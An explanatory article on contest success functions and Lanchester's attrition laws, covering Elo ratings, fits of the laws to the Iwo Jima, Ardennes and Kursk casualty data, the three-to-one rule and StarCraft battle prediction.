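# Contest Success Functions and Lanchester's Laws as Models of Skill against Numbers

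## Basic formulas for skill, numbers and the chance of winning

Contest success functions and Lanchester's laws are two families of formulas that relate the strength of rival sides to the outcome of a contest. Contest success functions come from economics. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, defined them as functions that give each player's probability of winning from the efforts of all the players. Effort may be money, soldiers, working hours or anything else a side can commit. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, included military combat, election campaigns, lawsuits and sibling rivalry among the conflicts these functions describe, and noted that the probability can also represent each side's share of the prize.

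Lanchester's laws come from equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) wrote in *Aircraft in Warfare* to measure the value of numbers in battle. The equations describe the rate at which two forces destroy each other. The Russian Osipov independently developed similar equations at about the same time. While a contest success function gives the probability of winning, Lanchester's equations give the course of the fight, including which side survives and how many of its members are left.

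Contest success functions and Lanchester's laws both address which side wins, and how surely, when one side is slightly more capable and the other has far more resources. The answer depends partly on how resources enter the formula, since doubling them may double a side's strength, quadruple it or increase it by much less. It also depends on how much chance affects the outcome.

### Lanchester's two laws

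Lanchester began by contrasting ancient and modern weapons. When men fight with swords, each man ordinarily faces one opponent, and the larger army's extra soldiers wait behind the line. When they fight with rifles, the whole larger army can shoot at the smaller one, so each man in the smaller army comes under heavier fire than he can return.

Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides at a given moment, and let α and β be their fighting effectiveness, meaning how fast one unit of a side destroys enemy units. Under aimed fire, where everyone can see a target, each unit destroys enemies at a steady rate. A side's losses are then proportional to the enemy's numbers:

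dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves dA/dB = βB/(αA), or αA dA = βB dB. Integration from the starting numbers A₀ and B₀ gives

αA² − βB² = αA₀² − βB₀²

The left-hand side therefore keeps its starting value for the whole battle. If that value is positive, A can never fall to zero, because the left-hand side would then be −βB², which is not positive. So only B can fall to zero, and side A wins if αA₀² is greater than βB₀². This is the square law, in which a side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

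Area fire leads to a different result. Soldiers who cannot see the enemy shoot into a region where they think he is, and their shots hit more often when more enemies occupy the region. Losses now depend on both numbers:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Dividing the two loss rates gives dA/dB = β/α, so αA − βB stays constant and side A wins if αA₀ is greater than βB₀. This is the linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times the number of units. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, observed that the linear law follows whenever the ratio of the two sides' loss rates does not depend on how many units each side has. This is why hand-to-hand fighting and blind artillery fire both follow it.

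Lanchester's best-known example shows how much the two laws' predictions differ. A Blue force of 1,000 men fights a Red force of 1,000 equally good men, but Red arrives in two groups of 500, one after the other. Under the square law, Blue has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, men left after the first group and √(866² − 500²), or about 707, after the second. Blue has lost 293 men and destroyed 1,000. Under the linear law, Blue loses 500 men to the first group and then draws with the second, 500 against 500. Lanchester admitted that the draw is slightly inexact, because near the end of the first fight several Blues will attack each of the last few Reds.

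Splitting a force can reverse the result of a battle. In MacKay's example, each green unit is three times as effective as a red unit, but the reds have twice the numbers. The reds win a single aimed-fire battle, since 2² is greater than 3. If the greens fight the reds in two equal halves, one after the other, the greens win and keep about 58% of their force. In general, fighting an enemy in N equal parts divides its strength by N under the square law but does not change it under the linear law.

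The laws differ just as much over the value of a better weapon. Lanchester supposed that a machine gunner does as much damage in a given time as sixteen riflemen, and asked how many gunners could replace 1,000 riflemen. The linear law gives about 63 (1,000 / 16), but the square law gives 250, because 16 × 250² = 1,000². The enemy fires as much as before at a quarter as many men, so each gunner survives a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does four times as much damage in total, not sixteen.

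He then set 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the gunners' strength is 16 × 100 = 1,600 and the riflemen's is 1,200, so the gunners win. If the riflemen instead advance until they can aim, losing half their men on the way, their strength is 600² = 360,000 and the gunners' is 16 × 100² = 160,000, so the riflemen win despite their losses.

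These formulas assume that a large force can use its full strength, which MacKay doubted is always possible. When one side greatly outnumbers the other, its many units compete for few targets, while the smaller side finds targets everywhere. He wrote equations for the early part of such a battle in which the larger side's kills depend only on how many enemies remain to shoot at. If 100 units face 1,000 and the 100 are forty times as effective, the 1,000 win under the square law, with a strength of 1,000,000 to 400,000. In MacKay's version, the larger side has fallen to about 135 by the time the smaller has lost half its units, and the smaller side is then stronger even if the square law holds for the rest of the battle. Outnumbering an enemy ten to one may therefore increase strength by much less than the hundredfold the square law gives.

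### The general law and the break-even ratio

Real fights need not match either extreme, and a single equation can cover both laws and everything between. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, used one to forecast battles in a video game whose players raise armies and fight in real time:

dA/dt = −βA^(2−n) B

dB/dt = −αB^(2−n) A

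Here n is the attrition order. The same steps as before, division and integration, show that αA^n − βB^n stays constant. Side A wins if

αA₀^n > βB₀^n

and it ends with (A₀^n − (β/α)B₀^n)^(1/n) units. Setting n = 1 recovers the linear law and n = 2 the square law.

Stanescu and colleagues interpreted n as a measure of how quickly a unit finds its next target, and argued that this, rather than the weapon's range, separates the linear law from the square law. At n = 2 a unit always has a target ready, so its rate of killing does not depend on how many enemies there are. At n = 1 it must search for targets, so doubling the enemy's numbers doubles its rate of killing. Values between 1 and 2 describe partial searching. At n = 1.56, the value that best fitted their simulated StarCraft battles, doubling the enemy's numbers raises each unit's rate of killing by about 36%. In Lanchester's example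 of the divided Red force, about 483 Blues would survive at that value, against 707 under the square law and none under the linear law.

The general law yields the break-even ratio, which is the advantage in skill that exactly offsets a given disadvantage in numbers. Setting the two strengths equal gives

α/β = (B₀/A₀)^n

A side outnumbered two to one needs units twice as effective at n = 1, about 2.9 times as effective at n = 1.56 and four times as effective at n = 2. The differences between these requirements grow quickly as the side becomes more outnumbered.

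| Enemy numbers, relative to one's own | Break-even ratio at n = 1 | At n = 1.56 | At n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.25 |
| 2 times | 2 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 3 times | 3 | 5.6 | 9 |
| 10 times | 10 | 36 | 100 |

The same formula gives the numerical disadvantage that a small advantage in skill can offset. Units that are 10% more effective can match an enemy 10% more numerous at n = 1, but only 6% more numerous at n = 1.56 and 5% at n = 2. A 10% edge is far too small to offset double the numbers under any of these laws, but the order still affects the larger side's losses. If 2,000 ordinary units fight 1,000 that are 10% more effective, the larger side loses about 1,100 units under the linear law and about 300 under the square law.

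These formulas need a number for effectiveness, and it is not obvious what that number should include. Lanchester had weapons in mind and thought that training and morale could not be put into an equation. Stanescu and colleagues went further, perhaps because a game lets them count everything. They started with the damage a unit deals per moment multiplied by the damage it can absorb, then let the estimate differ between players, because a player who handles a unit better gets more out of it. Under their definition, a unit that hits twice as hard and lasts twice as long is four times as effective. A force of such units matches an ordinary force twice its size at n = 2 and four times its size at n = 1. Someone who calls a side "twice as good" therefore has to say whether that means twice the damage, or twice the damage and twice the endurance.

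A common shortcut turns quality into extra numbers. MacKay's example is a force of 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, where the analyst counts each tank as 30 soldiers, gets 1,600 units, and squares that to get 2.56 million. MacKay objected that Lanchester's model is meant to separate numbers from effectiveness, and that this method squares both. If enemy fire falls on soldiers and tanks in proportion to their numbers, the right calculation multiplies the square of the 1,020 units by their average effectiveness, which gives about 1.63 million. His rule contradicts Lanchester's own rule for mixed forces, which gives about 1.23 million for the same army, less than half the shortcut's figure.

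### The ratio form

Lanchester's laws give the same winner every time for the same starting numbers. Contest success functions drop that certainty. The most common of them is the ratio form, which economists also call the Tullock form:

p = ax^r / (ax^r + by^r)

Here p is the first side's probability of winning, x and y are the resources of the two sides, and a and b are their skill. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

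p/(1 − p) = (a/b) × (x/y)^r

Skill and resources each contribute a factor, and r sets how much resources count. When r = 0, resources make no difference. As r grows, the side with more resources becomes increasingly likely to win.

Suppose the first side has a 10% edge in skill, so that a/b = 1.1. With equal resources, it would win 52% of the time. With half the other side's resources, it would win 44% of the time at r = 0.5, 35% at r = 1 and 22% at r = 2. By contrast, under Lanchester's laws, a side with a 10% edge in effectiveness and half the numbers always loses.

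In a contest success function, the two sides have equal chances when a/b = (y/x)^r, which is Lanchester's condition with r in place of n. To have an equal chance against an opponent with twice its resources, a side must be about 1.4 times as skilled at r = 0.5, 2 times at r = 1 and 4 times at r = 2.

That result depends on where skill sits in the formula. In the version above, it is outside the exponent. If skill instead multiplies resources, so that an hour of a better worker's time counts as 1.1 ordinary hours, it goes inside the exponent, and a side needs twice the skill to have an even chance against double the resources, whatever the value of r. For a 10% edge in skill, the choice hardly matters. At r = 2, moving skill inside the exponent raises the chance of winning against double the resources from 22% to 23%. For a large edge, it can change the favourite. At r = 2, a side with three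 times the skill and half the resources has a 43% chance of winning if skill is outside the exponent and a 69% chance if it is inside.

In the difference form, such as Hirshleifer's logistic curve, the odds depend on the gap between the two efforts, x − y, rather than on their ratio.

### Elo ratings as odds

Chess players and AI researchers measure playing strength on the Elo scale, and the Elo formula turns out to be the ratio form in other notation. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out the link in a study of programs that learn board games by playing against themselves. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, Elo's formula for A's expected score is

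E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Now give each player a strength, γ, equal to 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400. The term 10^(−D/400) is then the ratio of B's strength to A's, and the formula becomes

E = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Writing ax^r for A's strength and by^r for B's gives the ratio form exactly.

Neumann and Gros used the link to turn a pattern in ratings into a law about resources. Suppose that ratings rise by c points with every tenfold increase in some resource X, such as computing power. Strength is then proportional to X^(c/400), and a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent is

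E = 1 / (1 + (X(B)/X(A))^(c/400))

The decisiveness r is c/400, so a straight line on a plot of Elo points against the logarithm of a resource gives an estimate of r, even if the plot was made for another purpose.

A lead of D points corresponds to odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, or an expected score of 0.64, while 200 points gives about 3.2 to 1 and 400 points gives 10 to 1. On this scale, a 10% edge in skill adds about 17 points, and doubling one's resources adds about 120r points. A player with a 10% edge in skill who faces double the resources at r = 1 therefore starts about 104 points behind, which gives the 0.35 chance of winning in the earlier example.

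An Elo expected score counts a draw as half a win, so in games with many draws, a player with an expected score of 0.64 wins less than 64% of the time. Elo ratings also assume that strength can be measured on a single scale. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula gives A odds of 6 to 1 against C. It would be wrong for players whose styles counter one another, as in rock, paper, scissors.

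### The break-even point and the steepness around it

A model of skill against numbers needs a break-even ratio, at which an advantage in skill cancels a disadvantage in resources. It also needs a measure of steepness, which is how quickly the chance of winning changes as the contest moves away from that ratio. Lanchester's deterministic laws give only the break-even ratio, and under them the chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

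An even contest under the square law is unstable, as Lanchester noted, because any advantage that either side gains tends to grow. A tiny difference in starting strength therefore settles the result. With equal numbers, a side whose units are 10% more effective always wins, and 30% of its units survive. In the ratio form, a side with a 10% edge in skill and equal numbers wins only 52% of the time.

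Battle results vary, and Lanchester conceded that a law based on averages cannot hold rigidly when numbers are small. Stanescu and colleagues added this variation to the model because the same StarCraft fight can end differently depending on how the players control their units. They treated the final margin as normally distributed around αA^n − βB^n, with a fixed standard deviation that they set by experiment. If the predicted margin is zero, each side has an even chance. If it is one standard deviation, the favourite wins about 84% of the time, and at two standard deviations about 98%. The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths, so doubling both armies makes the favourite more likely to win. In the ratio form, doubling both sides' resources leaves the chances unchanged.

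Another way to add steepness keeps the ratio and raises it to a power s:

odds of A winning = (αA^n / βB^n)^s

The break-even ratio is still (B/A)^n, whatever the value of s. As s grows, the curve approaches Lanchester's deterministic result, in which the side with greater fighting strength always wins. With n = 1, a side that has a 10% edge in effectiveness but half the enemy's numbers has a chance of winning of about 0.47 at s = 0.2, 0.35 at s = 1 and 0.05 at s = 5. In all three cases, it would need twice the enemy's effectiveness to break even.

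This formula is also the ratio form, with r = ns and a/b = (α/β)^s. Wins and losses alone are therefore enough to estimate r, but not to tell a contest where numbers count heavily and luck plays a large part from one where numbers count less and luck plays a small part. Separating n from s requires an independent measure of effectiveness, such as the rate at which each side destroys the other's units. Casualty records can supply that measure, and so an estimate of n, but even a detailed record of a single battle gives almost no information about s, because the battle has only one winner.

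## The Ardennes, Kursk and Iwo Jima as tests of Lanchester's laws

To estimate the attrition order of a real battle, an analyst needs both sides' numbers and losses throughout the fighting. Starting and final strengths alone cannot distinguish the linear law from the square law, because either can reproduce them with a suitable choice of effectiveness. Few records contain more than these strengths, so the earliest tests compared many battles and assumed that only numbers differed between them. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) describes one such test, by Osipov in 1915. He kept the square law for smaller battles but proposed an order of 1.5 for larger ones, because a large army's casualties seemed to grow with the square root of its own size.

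Later tests mostly used a more general pair of equations with two exponents:

dA/dt = −βB^p A^q

dB/dt = −αA^p B^q

Here p is the exponent on the strength of the side that is shooting, and q is the exponent on the strength of the side under fire. The linear law has p = 1 and q = 1, and the square law has p = 1 and q = 0. Dividing one loss equation by the other and integrating, as before, gives n = p − q + 1, so each fitted pair of exponents implies an attrition order and a break-even ratio.

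### Iwo Jima

In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel published the first fit of the square law to a daily casualty record, using the American assault on Japanese-held Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. The Americans landed 54,000 troops at the start and another 19,000 within the first week, against 21,500 Japanese. Engel had American losses for each day, but for the Japanese he knew only their starting strength and that almost none were left at the end.

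He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths, which gave 0.0106 Japanese casualties per American per day. A similar calculation gave 0.0544 American casualties per Japanese soldier per day. He then used these two rates in the square law to predict American strength over time, and judged by eye that the prediction agreed with the actual strength.

Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the calculation and found that Engel's model has an R² (the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for) of 0.9937. Stymfal then searched by computer for the best-fitting version of each law. The best square law reached 0.9944. With both exponents free, the best fit was p = 1.05 and q = 0, which is almost exactly the square law, with an R² of 0.9946. But a wide range of other exponents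 also passed 0.99, and the linear law reached 0.90. The logarithmic law, in which each side's losses depend only on its own numbers, reached 0.94.

A poor model can also score well on this test. In the logarithmic fit, the Japanese lose about 52% of their remaining force every day, so fewer than 200 would have been alive after a week, but the battle lasted five weeks. The model still scores 0.94 because nobody recorded daily Japanese losses to check it against. Every model takes the two American reinforcements as inputs, and these produce much of the rise and fall in the curve. Stymfal's R² is also lenient because it comes from regressing the real strengths on the predicted ones, which does not penalize a prediction that is too low by a constant amount.

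Uncertainty about which law applies makes the estimate of skill uncertain too. Each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American under the square law, but the two were almost exactly equal under the linear law.

Stymfal considered Iwo Jima an extremely rare kind of battle because the defenders fought to the death, the fighting was continuous, and neither side switched between attack and defence. Constant effectiveness is most plausible under these conditions. Yet when he calculated Japanese effectiveness for each day, it varied widely and drifted downwards over the 36 days.

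### The Ardennes

Daily records for both sides became available in 1989, in a database of the Ardennes campaign, which comprised the German offensive of December 1944 and the Allied counterattack. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, combined each side's troops and weapons into one measure of strength. He counted an armoured personnel carrier as 5 soldiers, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40, which is the kind of conversion MacKay objected to. Using ten of the 33 days, he tried many combinations of effectiveness and exponents to find the one with the smallest squared error in daily losses. Two of his four models also had a posture factor, which raised one side's killing rate and lowered the other's according to who was attacking.

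Bracken concluded that the linear law fitted in all four cases, but the exponents match it only loosely. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) lists Bracken's values, with p between 0.8 and 1.3 and q between 0.7 and 1.2. The attrition order depends on the difference between p and q, so it ranges from 0.6 to 1.6. For parity, a side outnumbered two to one would need units about 1.5 times as effective at the low end and 3 times at the high end.

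Bracken's estimate of skill also depended on whom he counted. Allied soldiers came out 25% more effective than Germans when he included only combat troops, but equally effective when he added support troops. He inferred that the soldiers were equally capable, and that the Allies had put more of their soldiers into support, which made their combat troops more effective.

In *Attrition models of the Ardennes campaign*, Fricker (1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and estimated the parameters by regression. He found that neither the linear law nor the square law fitted. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best fit had p = 0 and q = 3, so a side's losses did not depend on the enemy's numbers and rose with the cube of its own. An army that doubled in size would then lose eight times as many men a day. This seems implausible, and the result reflects the method more than it does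 war.

Das notes in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* that Wiper, Pettit and Young's Bayesian estimates for the Ardennes differed substantially from estimates that minimise squared error.

### Inchon-Seoul and Kursk

Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War. The data did not fit a single square-law battle with constant effectiveness. They did fit a series of three square-law battles, with a new one starting every six or seven days, but they also fit three battles with constant daily casualties. Hartley and Helmbold therefore regarded the square law as neither proved nor disproved.

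Kursk, where Germany attacked the Soviet Union in July 1943, offered a better test, because the database covers 15 days and records the losses of both sides. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) fitted many versions of the general equations to both campaigns and found that a wide variety fitted about equally well, but none particularly well. Pincombe and colleagues report that the basic laws had an R² of about 0.3 on the Ardennes and about 0.1 on Kursk. These figures are far below those for Iwo Jima, but the comparison is unfair because each day's losses are much harder to predict than the number of troops left.

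Lucas and Turkes's result explains why the Ardennes studies disagreed. The model's error changes little as the exponents p and q move away from their best-fitting values, so a small change in the data or the fitting method can shift those values a long way.

Dinges suspected that counting troops who were not fighting caused part of the trouble. On 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, the Soviets had about 434,000 combat troops in the area and the Germans about 299,000, a Soviet advantage of almost 1.5 to 1. But the units that fought that day had about 253,000 Soviets and 263,000 Germans. When Dinges fitted the general equations by regression, R² was 0.11 for all units and 0.55 for fighting units. For units in contact with the enemy, whether or not they fought, R² was slightly negative, meaning that the model predicted losses less accurately than the average daily loss did.

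The linear law gave his best fit for the fighting units, with an R² of 0.62, against 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. It also had a higher R² than the regression with free exponents, which was possible only because the regression minimised errors in the logarithm of losses, while R² measures errors in the losses themselves. His best fit counted a tank as equal to one soldier, although the battle is famous for its tanks. Using Bracken's weights instead lowered R² only to 0.55.

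The table below gives the exponents from several of these fits, with the attrition order and the effectiveness each implies for a side outnumbered two to one. The last column ignores the posture factor.

| Battle and data | Fit | p | q | Attrition order | Effectiveness needed against double the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima | Stymfal, search | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 | 4.1 times |
| Ardennes, combat troops | Bracken, with posture | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 times |
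| Ardennes, all troops | Bracken, with posture | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Ardennes, combat troops | Bracken, without posture | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 times |
| Ardennes, whole campaign | Fricker, regression | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0.25 times |
| Kursk, all combat units | Dinges, regression | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 10.6 times |
| Kursk, fighting units | Dinges, search | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 times |
| Kursk, fighting units | Dinges, regression | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.1 | 0.9 times |

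The last two rows use the same days and troops, but one fit implies that numbers matter slightly more than in the square law, and the other that they have no effect.

### The logarithmic law

Several of these fits lean towards the logarithmic law:

dA/dt = −βA

dB/dt = −αB

Each side loses a fixed percentage of its own force per day, however strong the enemy is. The attrition order is 0, so the break-even ratio is 1 whatever the numbers. The side that loses the larger percentage shrinks faster, even if it has more troops. This law is the least intuitive of the three. Analysts arrived at it from casualty data, and Lanchester never proposed it.

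Older battles give similar results. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) describes Willard's study of land battles fought between 1618 and 1905. Willard plotted the logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' casualties against the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers. The slope of that line is n − 1, so the square law predicts 1, the linear law 0 and the logarithmic law −1. (Fain's text links 0 to the square law and 1 to the linear law, but her equation does not support this.) Willard's slopes ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, and most were near −0.5. Fain repeated the analysis on 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, most of them lasting two or three days, and obtained −0.59. That corresponds to an order n of about 0.4, between the linear and logarithmic laws, though the relationship accounted for only about 7% of the variation.

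One explanation is that many casualties do not come from enemy fire. Losses to disease and desertion grow with the size of an army, and the Kursk figures include illness and non-battle injuries. Pincombe and colleagues report that Fricker concluded that a soldier's risk of being hit stayed roughly constant across the enemy strengths that occurred.

Another explanation is that commanders match their forces to the threat they expect. If both sides grow together, a side's own numbers track the enemy's, and the logarithmic law can appear to fit even when enemy numbers cause the losses. Pincombe and colleagues tested this on Kursk, where the two sides' daily numbers had a correlation of 0.6. As the ratio of Soviet to German troops rises, the ratio of Soviet to German losses should fall under the square law, stay constant under the linear law and rise under the logarithmic law. It rose, with a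 correlation of 0.70. They concluded that the data unequivocally supported the logarithmic law and that matching of forces could not explain the result.

That conclusion is too strong for two weeks of one battle. It also relies on counts of fighting units only. On a day when more Soviet units fight, both the Soviet troop count and Soviet losses go up, so losses would rise with a side's own numbers even if each unit's losses depended entirely on the enemy.

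Pincombe and colleagues multiplied the tonnage of small-arms ammunition that the Germans fired each day at Kursk by the number of Soviet troops, and the result had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. This is what the linear law predicts if one counts bullets instead of soldiers. However, Lanchester's laws assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots, and from the fourth day onwards the amount the Germans fired had no relation to how many German soldiers were fighting. *Fractal Effects in Lanchester Models of Combat* suggests that this may be because crowding and limited weapon range prevent a force from applying all its strength.

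### Disagreement over the verdict

The Dupuy Institute, an American research organisation that helped to compile the Kursk data, considers the matter settled. Its *Lanchester equations have been weighed* lists nine tests published or written since 1975 and concludes that none established the square law or, really, the linear law. The institute is not a neutral judge, because it has its own combat model, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, which its *Lanchester Equations* pages say it validates against its own battle databases. Five of the nine tests also use the same two weeks at Kursk, so the tests are not fully independent.

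Tang (2006), in *Extending the Lanchester's Square Law to Better Fit the Attrition*, argued instead that the square law should apply to the Ardennes because soldiers there aimed at enemies in bunkers and ditches. He added a posture factor and treated the day on which the Germans stopped attacking as a parameter to be fitted. His squared error was 39% lower than Bracken's and 20% lower than that of Chen and Chu, who had made the same two additions to the linear law.

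This improvement is real, but it is not enough to support the square law. A law can fit better than its rivals and still fit poorly, and Lucas and Turkes found that no law with constant effectiveness fitted the campaign very well. The ranking of the laws also depended on how the analysts handled a single switch from attack to defence. If the square law held in the Ardennes, one would expect it to fit best under more than one set of choices.

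Posture may matter more than the choice of law. Lucas and Dinges, whose work Pincombe and colleagues describe, divided Kursk into four phases from the German point of view: attack on prepared defences, attack on hasty defences, defence against the counterattack, and withdrawal. When they fitted effectiveness separately for each phase, R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. But predicting the average loss for each phase, without using force sizes, also gave an R² of 0.8, so the laws explained little that the phase alone did not.

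This is weaker evidence against the importance of numbers than it seems, because force sizes changed little. Between the second day and the last, total German combat manpower at Kursk stayed between about 294,000 and 307,000. Nobody can measure the effect of doubling a force from a battle in which it varied by 4%. Fourteen usable days are also too few to estimate separate exponents for tanks, artillery and infantry. The failure of the tests is good evidence that a Lanchester law with constant effectiveness does not predict daily losses in a large campaign, but it tells us little about what would have happened if one side had brought twice as many troops.

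### Numbers and victory

These tests all concern losses, whereas a contest success function concerns who wins. Fain found that force ratios did not predict success well in either Willard's battles or her own. The attacker won 34 of her 60 engagements, the defender won 23, and 3 were unclear. Researchers had decided the winner from casualties, ground gained and their own estimate of how far the commander had achieved his objective, so their definition of winning may explain some of the mismatch between force ratios and outcomes.

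In the ratio form, a weak link between force ratios and victory would appear as a decisiveness r close to zero. But an estimate of r from numbers alone would probably be too low. Commanders choose many of their battles, and a commander with fewer troops is more likely to fight when he has better ground, better soldiers or surprise. In the battles that are fought, the smaller side therefore tends to have the larger skill term, a/b, and omitting that term makes numbers seem to matter less than they do. A reliable estimate would need a measure of quality that does not depend on the result, or battles in which the commanders' judgement did not determine the numbers.

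Researchers had tried to build such a measure for Fain's engagements. They estimated each side's combat power by adjusting its firepower for posture, terrain and weather and, where the record justified it, for training, morale and leadership. When Fain replaced the ratio of numbers with the ratio of combat power, her slope changed from −0.59 to +0.47, closer to what Lanchester's laws predict. But the analysts made these adjustments long after the battles, and knowing that a side won is likely to make its leadership look better.

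### The three-to-one rule

Military planners often use the simpler rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (Liang and Zhong, 2025) cites a version that requires this advantage on each main line of attack. It also cites critics who object that nobody has clearly defined the units of strength or found good evidence for the rule.

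Liang and Zhong asked when the rule would follow from the square law with random noise. Each side gives up after losing a certain fraction of its force, and the attacker starts with 60 units against 20. Without noise, both sides reach their limits together when the defender's effectiveness, relative to the attacker's, equals

9 × [1 − (1 − f₁)²] / [1 − (1 − f₂)²]

where f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of losses that the attacker and defender will accept. If the two fractions are equal, the ratio is 9, the square of the three-to-one advantage. If the attacker gives up after losing 30% and the defender after 50%, the ratio is 6.12, because a defender who will accept more losses does not need to fight as well.

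With noise, the attacker can win or lose whether the defender's effectiveness is above or below this threshold. The attacker's chance of winning moves towards 50% as the battle goes on, falling from a high value if the defender's effectiveness is below the threshold and rising from a low value if it is above. With limits of 30% and 50%, the defender kept an advantage even when its effectiveness was somewhat below the threshold of 6.12.

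The noise in this model seems too large. Liang and Zhong treat casualties as random events among individual soldiers, but they set the variance of the attacker's losses to the expected loss multiplied by the number of attackers. If casualties occur independently at the rate the square law gives, the variance should equal the expected loss. With 60 attackers, the standard deviation is then nearly eight times too large. This exaggerates the role of luck and probably explains some of the drift towards 50%. The threshold of 9 does not depend on the noise.

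The more serious problem is that no defenders in the battle data were nine times as effective as their attackers. By Engel's figures, the Japanese at Iwo Jima, in some of the strongest defences of the war, were about five times as effective as the Americans. Under the square law, the Americans needed about 2.3 times the Japanese numbers to break even, and they landed 3.4 times as many. Bracken's posture factor favoured the attacker in the Ardennes and made no difference for the fighting units at Kursk.

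Fain found that defenders in fortified positions killed at almost three times the attackers' rate, and that defenders also had the advantage in delaying actions. Attackers seemed to do better against prepared positions and hasty defences. No single ratio could cover all these cases. However, the three-to-one rule concerns local attacks, while most of the fits describe whole campaigns, in which an attacker may have three to one at the decisive point and far less overall.

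## StarCraft battles and outnumbered teams of trained agents

Historical battles are poor tests of Lanchester's laws because nobody can repeat them with different numbers or measure the quality of the troops separately. In StarCraft, every unit has a known damage rate and known hit points (the damage it can take before it dies), and a simulator can run thousands of fights between armies of any size. Some researchers have used the game to predict which of two armies will win, which tests the attrition order. Others have trained programs to win with the smaller army, which shows how much skill can make up for numbers.

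### The general law for mixed armies

Stanescu and colleagues wanted a rule that a StarCraft-playing program could use during a game to decide whether to attack. The general Lanchester law assumes identical, healthy soldiers, but a StarCraft army mixes several types of unit, many already wounded.

For mixed armies, they replaced the effectiveness α with the average effectiveness of the army's units. If the army has A units, its strength is then

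(average α) × A^n = (sum of all α) × A^(n−1)

A new unit therefore adds its own effectiveness and increases the contribution of every other unit. This is MacKay's rule for mixed forces with n in place of 2. The rule can overvalue weak units. Adding ten harmless units to ten marines, the game's basic infantry, raises the army's strength by 47% at n = 1.56, because 2^0.56 is 1.47. That increase would be reasonable if the enemy wasted shots on the harmless units, but a competent enemy shoots the marines first.

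For wounded units, they considered one healthy marine against two marines with half their health. Adding up damage and hit points suggests a draw. In fact the pair wins, because the two of them kill the healthy marine in the time he takes to kill one of them. To find what a wounded marine is worth, they took k marines with 1/k of their health each, who kill a healthy marine at the moment they lose one of their own. If m is the strength of a healthy marine and w that of a wounded one, the law requires

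k^n × w − m = (k − 1)^n × w

At n = 1.65, a marine with half his health is worth 1/2.14 of a healthy one, and a marine with a quarter of his health is worth 1/3.72. These values are close to 1/2 and 1/4, so Stanescu and colleagues made strength proportional to remaining health, setting a unit's starting effectiveness to its damage rate times its current hit points. At n = 1.56, the same equation gives a value of 1/3.14 for the marine with a quarter of his health, so this approximation slightly undervalues badly wounded units.

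They then adjusted these starting values for each player using past battles. Since αA^n − βB^n should stay constant during a fight, they computed it for each recorded battle from the starting armies and again from the survivors, and looked for the effectiveness values that made the observed results most likely. With normally distributed errors, this means minimizing the squared differences between the two figures. Because the method compares two moments in a battle, it can also use battles that were not fought to the end.

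They also penalised values far from damage times hit points, to avoid fitting noise. The same penalty rules out setting every effectiveness to zero, which would otherwise close all the gaps.

### Predicting simulated battles

Stanescu and colleagues tested the rule on battles in SparCraft, a StarCraft combat simulator. The armies combined seven types of unit, some melee and some ranged. Units in both armies followed the same script, firing at the enemy in range with the highest ratio of damage rate to hit points, or moving towards the nearest enemy if none was in range. The single order that predicted best was about 1.56.

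They trained the rule on between 10 and 500 battles, then used it to predict the winners of 500 others. They compared the results with those of a Bayesian model that Stanescu published with other colleagues in 2013, in which ten marines count exactly ten times as much as one.

| Training battles | Lanchester law, order 1.56 | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.8% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 91.0% | 86.9% |
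| 50 | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 89.4% |
| 200 | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| 500 | 93.2% | 91.2% |

The Lanchester rule had a harder test, with more unit types and armies up to twice as large. However, much of its lead on small training sets comes from starting with the game's damage and hit-point figures. With 500 training battles the lead shrinks to two points, which is probably a better estimate of what the extra weight on numbers contributes.

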